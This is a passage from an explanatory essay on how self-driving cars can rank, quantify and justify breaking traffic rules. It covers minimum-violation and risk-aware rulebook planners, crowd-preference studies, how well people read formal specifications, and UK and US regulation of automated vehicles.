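Halder and colleagues write the rules in STL and search for the best trajectory as a whole. In their intended system, an ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every rule, and the minimum-violation planner takes over only if that fails and the trajectory can't be repaired. Because this second planner breaks rules deliberately, they want a human operator or an automatic check to approve its plan. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. If people give the approval, a fleet's requests could back up, as those from Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

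Strict ranking is very sensitive to small differences. In a hypothetical example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory with violation scores of 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next ranks above one with scores of 3.006 and 2. They therefore sort each rule's violations into intervals and compare the interval numbers. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might then count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

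Intervals also make it possible to combine all the scores into a single number. In the paper's example of a broken-down vehicle, the rules are, from the top, to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. Collision has the values 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane-keeping 0 to 3. These need one, three and two binary digits. Writing the digits side by side gives

s = 32·(collision) + 4·(progress) + (lane)

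Passing the vehicle and returning promptly to the lane scores (0, 1, 1), so s = 5. Staying behind it scores (0, 5, 0), so s = 20, and a trajectory with a collision scores (1, 4, 0), so s = 48. The lower rules can never together outweigh a higher one, so the totals put the trajectories in the same order as the ranking does.

The usual STL margin causes a different problem here because it measures only the worst moment of a violation. A car that strays a metre over the line and returns has the same margin as one that strays a metre and stays there. Halder and colleagues add the duration of the violation to its size. When they tested a measure based on duration alone, the simulated car left the road to make way for an ambulance and did not return.

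The planner finds a low value of s by trial. It generates up to 1,000 random variations of the steering and acceleration, moves towards those with the lowest totals, and repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. It also stores the best trajectory found so far. A finite number of trials cannot guarantee that it finds the best possible trajectory.

In a simulated junction with 12 rules, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, braked hard when an impatient driver cut in, and then followed that driver. Halder and colleagues also compared methods on 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad library:

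| | Single combined score | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to plan | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios with no solution found | Not a failure mode of this method | 51.3% |

When solving for one rule at a time produced a trajectory, the trajectory was about as good as the one from the combined score. On the same combined score, the planner did at least as well as each of five other search methods in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the method.

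These results show that the planner can follow a ranking quickly, but not that it is fast enough for a real road. The simulated car makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and each plan took nearly twice that long to compute on a workstation processor. That delay is workable in a simulation, which can be paused until the plan is ready. Halder and colleagues still have to scale some of the scores by hand, and they plan to test the method on real vehicles.

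The results also provide little evidence about whether the ranking is right. In the example of the broken-down van, progress ranks above lane-keeping, so the car passes. In the list of 12 rules, however, lane-keeping ranks above keeping traffic flowing and arriving on schedule, so a car with that list would probably wait behind the van. The intervals do not change this, because the interval for compliance contains only a score of exactly zero. The list also treats every collision as equally bad, so if all the available trajectories end in a crash, the car chooses among them by lower rules such as lane-keeping, regardless of impact speed. Halder and colleagues say other intervals are possible, and a designer should certainly use them here.

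### When the outcome is uncertain

The planner in those tests assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed and direction, but the driver who cut in did not. A rulebook compares finished outcomes, but a car has to choose its trajectory before other drivers respond. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) extends the 2019 rulebook, which she co-wrote, to account for this uncertainty.

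In her example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 25 m from a group of pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody will step into the road whatever the car does. Slowing at all adds a 0.9% chance, because somebody may take this as an invitation to cross, and braking harder than 3 m/s² adds another 1%. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

| What the car does | Chance that someone enters the road | Speed if it hits them | Average collision score | Other violations |
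|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | None |
| Brakes gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | Slows traffic a little |
| Brakes to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | No collision | 0 | Slows traffic; uncomfortable |
| Keeps its speed, moves 1 m out of its lane | 0.1% | No collision | 0 | Leaves its lane |

Braking gently is worse on average than keeping speed under the collision rule, because it makes it ten times as likely that somebody steps out. Its average collision score is nearly eight times as high, where lower is better. Comparing finished outcomes is misleading here because it ignores this difference in likelihood. The two actions tie if nobody steps out, and if somebody does, braking gently scores 175 against 225 for keeping speed.

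This depends heavily on the 0.9%, which Wongpiromsarn assumed for the illustration. Braking gently would have the lower average if the car's slowing led somebody to step out in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such encounters. A designer would need measurements of how pedestrians respond to slowing cars, which the example doesn't include.

Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure, which reduces the range of possible scores to one number, and a threshold. The rule's new score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The ranking then compares these scores as before. She considers four measures:

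- **Expected value:** the average score, weighted by probability.
- **Worst case:** the highest score that could occur.
- **Value at risk:** the lowest figure that the score has at least a given chance, such as 99.9%, of not exceeding.
- **Conditional value at risk:** the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 0.1%.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. Over the worst 1% of cases, keeping speed averages 22.5 and braking gently 175. Over the worst 0.1%, keeping speed averages 225 and braking gently still averages 175, so braking gently becomes the better choice. At 99.9%, the value at risk for keeping speed is zero, because the chance of a collision is exactly 0.1%. With a threshold of zero, the car then keeps its speed, since this breaks none of the other rules. Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the remaining 0.1% is. A fleet that met 10,000 such groups in a day would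 hit ten people on average, at 54 km/h.

Under a stricter setting, only braking to a stop and moving over are acceptable, and the choice between them depends on the lane rule's threshold. The car moves over if the threshold allows a deviation of 1 m, and stops otherwise. Braking gently is the best choice only if the designer sets the collision threshold at 175 or more. That would mean tolerating an impact at 13.2 m/s, which seems hard to justify.

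Wongpiromsarn proves that the extended ranking never puts A above B, B above C and C above A. If another trajectory has a lower risk score than the chosen one on some rule, the chosen trajectory has a real chance of a better outcome on at least one rule that does not rank below that one. This helps an engineer explain a decision to a regulator. But the explanation is only as good as the probabilities, and the paper's only evidence is this calculation, with no simulation or road test.

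### Tiny risks under a top rule

The van case also changes when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a car that passes the van has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an oncoming vehicle head-on, with a collision score of 400. Its average collision score is then 0.0004. If waiting has a collision score of zero, the car waits, even if progress ranks above the line rule, because collision ranks above both.

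By the same reasoning, the car should stay parked, where its risk of a collision is almost zero, because every trip adds some risk. If collisions rank first and there is no threshold below which risk is ignored, adding a progress rule at the bottom of the ranking does not change this result.

Waiting behind the van also carries some risk, since another driver might hit the car from behind. The car would then compare two tiny, uncertain risk estimates and ignore everything else, because the two are almost never exactly equal. So a tiny risk under a top rule overrides every lower rule unless the designer sets a threshold below which risks count as equal, as Wongpiromsarn does.

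The threshold is then hard to choose. Mobileye's target is one fatal accident in a billion hours. If each car passes a stopped vehicle once every ten hours, a fleet does so a hundred million times in a billion hours. To meet the target, the chance of a fatal crash on each pass would have to stay below one in a hundred million, even if nothing else ever went wrong. A planner is unlikely to predict what an oncoming driver will do that accurately.

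A risk threshold for each plan also does not limit the risk of a whole manoeuvre. If a car replans several times a second, every short plan could meet the threshold while the total risk builds up. The designer would have to cap the total risk of the manoeuvre or require a clear view of the road before it begins. Requiring a clear view is closer to how RSS works, and to goal-aware RSS, which lets the car begin a manoeuvre only from a state where it can complete it.

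### Missing rules

The pedestrian example has only four rules, which concern collisions with pedestrians, lane-keeping, traffic flow and comfort. If the car moved over and hit an oncoming vehicle, its only violation under these rules would be leaving its lane by a metre. Wongpiromsarn chose the four from a larger rulebook as the ones relevant to the scene, which has no oncoming traffic. But she says the example was prompted by a real incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

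A ranking cannot make up for a missing rule, because it compares trajectories only on the rules it contains. For example, an autonomous car might brake repeatedly for no reason until a third car hits the car behind it. Under the RSS rules, this trajectory and a steady one both score zero, so no ordering of those rules ranks the steady one higher.

However, a rulebook makes a missing rule easier to add. A hard rule against uncomfortable braking would be dangerous, since the car must sometimes brake sharply. The same rule is harmless when ranked below all the others, and it would be enough to stop car A's uncomfortable braking, which serves no higher rule. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference between two outcomes. A designer can therefore include comfort, courtesy and local habits without rechecking all the earlier decisions.

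The proof does not cover rules added higher in the ranking, where important missing rules probably belong. After the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, it needed a rule to check for people under the car before moving. That rule would have to rank above clearing the traffic lane, and adding it there could change any decision in which the two conflict. The car had also misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. If it had scored its options using that classification, even a well-ordered rulebook might have led it to pull over.

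### Who sets the order

nuTonomy's rulebooks contained about 15 rules for a limited range of roads. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Ranking 12 groups completely means deciding which group takes priority in each of 66 pairs. Each decision implies that preventing violations in the lower group, however serious, never justifies any violation in the higher group.

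They regard people's safety as fixed at the top of the order and the rest as open to discussion. They think national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers could fill in the remaining order themselves. This is a sensible division of labour, but it assumes that a debate would produce an order. The next section considers whether people agree on one.

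One of their examples shows what a regulator would have to defend. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The planner may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it cannot avoid a crash. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If collisions that are its fault count as worse than those others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, at about 4 m/s if it brakes at once.

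Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking fully captures the idea of RSS. It captures the aim of never being to blame, but it would also make the car choose a faster blameless crash over a slower culpable one, however large the difference in speed. RSS contains no such instruction. A regulator could rank injury above fault and use fault only to decide between about equally harmful crashes, but "about equally" would again need a threshold.

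## When people and the law want a driving rule broken

A public debate can settle the order of priority in a rulebook only if people broadly agree on which driving is better. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at Motional, a self-driving company, tested whether they do in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and drove a car through them in 576 different ways. They showed 65 online workers pairs of videos of the same scene and asked which showed the more reasonable driving. The workers, who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

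### Where drivers agree

On 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten people chose the same video. On 11%, the vote was 60 to 40 or closer.

Helou and colleagues compared these votes with a rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook ranked collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users highest, and speed limits and lane-keeping near the bottom. A statistical model turned the votes into a score for each drive, and the higher-scoring drive in each pair counted as the group's choice. In 118 pairs the rulebook ranked neither drive above the other, so a small decision tree trained on the votes decided those. The table also includes a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It used the same 14 violation scores but could weight them however best fitted the votes.

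| Share of people who chose the more popular video | Pairs | Rulebook matched the group | Random forest matched the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 87% | 93% |

Overall, the rulebook matched the group's choice on 78% of pairs, the random forest on 82%, and the median person on 84%. The comparison slightly favours people, because their own votes helped determine the group's choice.

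The bottom row, where people were nearly unanimous, matters most for a designer. The rulebook still did not match their choices on about 13% of these pairs, or roughly 100, compared with about 7% for the random forest. So perhaps half of the rulebook's clear errors come from its strict ranking, and the rest from missing rules, badly chosen scores or noise in the votes.

Some of the pairs show what went wrong. In one, all 14 people preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed very close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side above that clearance, so it favoured the close pass. In another, all 14 rejected a car that changed lanes to stay clear of a pedestrian who was not in the road. There, the rule required more room than people thought necessary, so the ranking was not at fault. The experts had also left out rules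 on comfort and on yielding at pedestrian crossings.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-priority rule, with the threshold learned from data. Letting the data decide everything would be risky. In one pair that people compared, the car hit either a vehicle or a vulnerable road user, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest chose the collision with the vulnerable road user, even though about 14% of all the pairs included a crash. This supports giving injury avoidance a fixed priority, even if the lower rules are open to trade-offs.

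The study covered only sunny weather and two simple road maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users did not react to the car, and the videos sometimes left it unclear whether a collision had occurred. The car broke four rules per drive on average, and it broke none in only about 4% of drives. The results are therefore good evidence of how people compare violations, but they hardly test whether people accept driving that follows every rule.

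Later work has looked at driving that obeys the rules. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), researchers simulated a hundred trajectories at a stop sign and a hundred at a pedestrian crossing, all of which satisfied the STL rule for their scene. They made fifty pairs of clearly different trajectories and learned each participant's preferences from their choices. The method is worthwhile only if people care about differences that the rule ignores, and passengers seem to. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of rural roads, notes that passengers may feel insecure in a technically safe car if its driving style differs from their own, and that no single style suits everybody.

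### Reading a specification

People can compare two videos fairly well, but a regulator who approves a rule set has to judge every run it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, used a game of capture the flag on a grid to test whether people can do this. Each of 62 adults saw 30 specifications in STL and had to decide, for each one, whether a robot that obeyed it would always win. A specification could fail because some permitted plan lost the game, or because no plan could satisfy it. The participants were therefore judging whether each specification was sufficient, in the sense used here for driving rules.

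They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people liked the English version best.

People were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win, but they made the more dangerous error of accepting or misdiagnosing more than half of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

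The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did somewhat better. Siu and colleagues report a modest rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score, rather than an accuracy for each group. These experts were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

The following year, in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them draw example paths before answering. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with drawing, depending on whether the software checked the paths, and 62% without it. The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people took. These figures are higher than 45%, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. This time, familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect. When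 the software did not check the paths, 34% broke the specification they were meant to satisfy.

Halder and colleagues point out in response to these studies that, in engineering practice, experts write the specifications or derive them from data. This is partly fair, since most of the participants were beginners, the game was new to all of them, and experts seldom check formulas by hand. But experts also need to know what the rules they write permit, and confidence is not a reliable sign that they do.

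A formula from the preference study shows how easily a reader can be misled. The rule in English is that the car must stop before the stop sign. In the formula, the car must eventually reach a state, and then remain in it, where

x − x_stop ≥ 0 and v = 0

Here x is the car's position, x_stop is the sign's position and v is the car's speed. If x increases in the direction of travel, the formula requires the car to stop at or beyond the sign and never set off again. The formula alone doesn't show which way the researchers measured position or whether their simulation ends at the sign.

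Suppose 20 of the 200 rules in a rule set permit something harmful, and a reviewer notices 40% of these faults, leaving 12. A second, equally good reviewer would reduce that to about seven if the two miss faults independently. If both tend to stop checking a rule once they find one good run that it allows, they will miss many of the same faults, and more than seven will remain.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate runs that only just satisfy a specification and show them to the reviewer. The search programs used to test RSS could do much of this. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wanted to discard runs in which a car came too close while complying with RSS, but those are the runs a reviewer should see, preferably as videos.

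### Open terms and exceptions in traffic law

Traffic codes contain open terms such as "sufficient" distance because legislators cannot list every situation in advance. Legislators can instead leave part of the decision to drivers, and afterwards to the police and courts. The courts then supply details missing from the text.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, collected twenty rules that German courts had inferred about a single road marking, the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1, an older language model, to translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The model translated 15 correctly when told to describe the traffic scene before writing code, 12 with ordinary examples, and 11 with a simplified form of English. Twenty rules are too few to show that the first method is better, but a quarter of the translations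 were wrong even with that method.

One rule forbids a driver to overtake using the oncoming lane when the line is solid. In the Prolog version, the prohibition applies if both vehicles are driving in the same lane. A parked van is not driving, so this clause would not stop a car from going round it. But the model also listed, as background knowledge, that nobody may cross a solid line, which would stop the car. Whether the car passes the van therefore depends on how the translator treats a fact the original sentence leaves unstated.

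A rule can include exceptions as extra conditions, such as permission to use a cycle lane to avoid a crash. Halder and colleagues say that listing every exception is cumbersome and often intractable. The same two conflicting rules may need different exceptions on a motorway and outside a school.

Deontic logic offers another method. According to Manas and colleagues, early work treated traffic laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes break with justification. The car then needs a way to recognise a justification. Manas and colleagues also describe an experimental system in which one program retrieves the relevant laws and a language model interprets them for the planner, separating binding laws from advice. Such a system could handle exceptions that nobody had listed, but proving beforehand how the car will behave would be much harder.

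### The Law Commissions' three questions

In *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *driverless car consultation sparks debate*, the Commissions chose these as examples of the broader question of when a vehicle should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules.

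PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions open consultation into new rules for UK’s self-driving future* gives the example of a driver who mounts the pavement to make room for an emergency vehicle. An engineer could write this exception as a fixed set of conditions. For example, the car might be allowed to mount the pavement at walking pace if an ambulance is behind it, the lane is blocked and the pavement is empty. The car would still have to detect all three conditions correctly.

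The exception for speed is even easier to formalise. The Commissions' analysis of the responses discusses exceeding limits "within accepted tolerances". If a planner may drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, its limit is 33 mph. The difficulty is that the tolerance would cover a fleet that always drives at 33 mph as well as a human driver who briefly strays over the limit.

Edging through pedestrians is harder to specify because it depends on how people will react. A car that keeps the RSS distance from every pedestrian may never get through a dense crowd. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), researchers showed people sketches of a slow passenger cart among pedestrians. The answers suggested that people would not necessarily make way for the cart, even though it was faster than they were. These answers are stated preferences,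 not observed behaviour, but they give a designer little reason to rely on a crowd to make way.

According to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), most respondents rejected edging that carried any chance of injury. A few thought that automated vehicles would struggle to make progress without posing "some small but credible threat". IAM RoadSmart, a road-safety charity, would be concerned about allowing edging until manufacturers could show that their cars detect people "with 100% safety". No sensor can meet that standard, so this is in practice a ban. Cycling Scotland (2019) welcomed the Commissions' decision to leave all three questions open at that stage.

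The few respondents have a point about progress, because a pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop can hold it up indefinitely. But a threat works only if the pedestrian believes that the car might not stop, and a rule that permits such threats has to specify how much risk the car may impose. None of the rule sets discussed so far gives a numerical limit on that risk for pedestrians in a crowd.

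### A careful and competent driver

In their third consultation, from December 2020 to March 2021, the Commissions asked how safe an automated vehicle should be. The response by the Urban Transport Group reproduces the three standards on offer:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

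Some of the cases above could meet one of these standards and fail another. The standard about fault is close to the aim of RSS. The car whose needless braking made two others collide might meet it, but would fail the standard of a competent and careful driver, who would not brake like that. Waymo's crash rates are mainly evidence about the comparison with the average driver, and a fleet could meet that standard even while its cars were blocking ambulances.

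The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) published their final recommendations in January of that year, and the Automated Vehicles Act followed in 2024. The Act's explanatory notes list all three consultation papers (*Related documents*, 2024). The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government called for evidence on what the statement should contain.

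The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This definition allows for occasional infractions and limits how often they may happen, but it does not specify when a planner should cross a solid line.

A planner also cannot compute what a careful and competent driver would do. A developer has to choose a model of such a driver, and that choice can determine whether the car's driving is judged careful and competent. Waymo compared its car in the Santa Monica crash with an attentive driver, but a careful driver, in the ordinary sense, would also have slowed down for the school beforehand.

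### Rules for emergencies in California and Texas

After autonomous vehicles blocked ambulances and fire engines, American states gave the companies that run them more specific duties. Under California's rules, in force since July 2026, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and move their vehicles out of emergency zones when directed. Waymo took far longer than 30 seconds to answer at least one call during the San Francisco power cut. A program can check the 30-second limit from a telephone log, without anyone having to judge whether the company was careful.

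Leaving an emergency zone is a progress requirement, and it can conflict with other rules, as a deadline for merging can. A car surrounded by fire hoses, parked vehicles and people may be able to leave only by crossing a line, mounting a kerb or driving over a hose. If its planner ranks the rule against that manoeuvre above a direction to leave, the car will stay where it is. The designer has to decide beforehand which rules an official's direction can override, and the rule against driving at people should not be one of them.

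Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, requiring licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency plan can address problems that no rule for a single car covers, such as who speaks to the fire service and how many staff are on duty, but it does not determine whether a car halfway through a U-turn should go forward or back.

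### The case for refusing exceptions

Regulators also have good reasons to refuse an exception that many human drivers make. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature in its driver-assistance software let them roll through some all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature after NHTSA raised the matter.

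At 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 m, so the risk is small if the car has seen everyone. But if each of 54,000 cars rolled through five junctions a day and failed to notice somebody once in a million times, the fleet would miss someone about once every four days. A full stop would give the sensors more time to detect the person and the person more time to react, though some risk would remain.

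A full stop is also easy to check. An officer can watch the wheels from the roadside, or a program can check a recording of the car's speed. If the car were allowed to roll through when nobody is near, the officer would also need to know who was there and what the car could detect. Much of that evidence belongs to the company, and companies do not always share it, as the hearing on the San Francisco power cut showed.

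Police officers often let a driver off for a harmless violation, but they judge one driver after the fact, whereas a company that programs the same violation decides in advance for every car it sells. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the system, when active, to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates.

The argument is strong for stop signs, where obeying the rule delays the car by a few seconds, but much weaker when obeying a rule holds up an ambulance or leaves a car stuck behind a parked van all night. A regulator who refuses every exception has to accept those delays or change the law that causes them.

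### Three ways to permit a violation

Permission to break a driving rule can come from a written exception, the rule's place in a ranking, or a standard that somebody applies afterwards.

| | Closed rules with exceptions | Ranked rules | Open standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided in advance | Every exception and its conditions | The order, the scores and any thresholds | A general level of care |
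| Van parked beside a solid line | The car passes if an exception covers the van | The car passes if enough delay outranks the line | The car may pass if a careful driver would |
| Checking a recording | A program can do it | A program can do it, but must also work out what else the car could have done | Experts, a regulator or a court must judge |
| Likely failure | A situation that nobody listed | A slight violation of a high rule outweighs a serious one lower down | The designer learns the answer only after harm has occurred |

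Closed exceptions suit violations that have clear conditions and that officials need to check quickly, such as mounting an empty pavement for an ambulance, but they work badly for crowds. Ranking works better for combinations of rules that nobody foresaw, and the rulebook in the Reasonable Crowd study matched the group's choices almost as well as an ordinary person did. But on some pairs its result was the opposite of what every participant had chosen, and a regulator would struggle to defend those decisions to the public.

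An open standard cannot run a controller, because the car has to act before anyone judges the result. The standard is more useful for testing a rule set before approval. A regulator could look for runs in which the car obeys every rule and ask experienced drivers whether a careful and competent person would have driven that way. If most of them said no, the developer would have to change a rule, an exception or the ranking of the rules.

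Courts do something similar when they interpret a law, which is how Germany came to have twenty rules about one white line. But courts work slowly and only on cases that reach them, while a software update can change overnight how a whole fleet treats that line.
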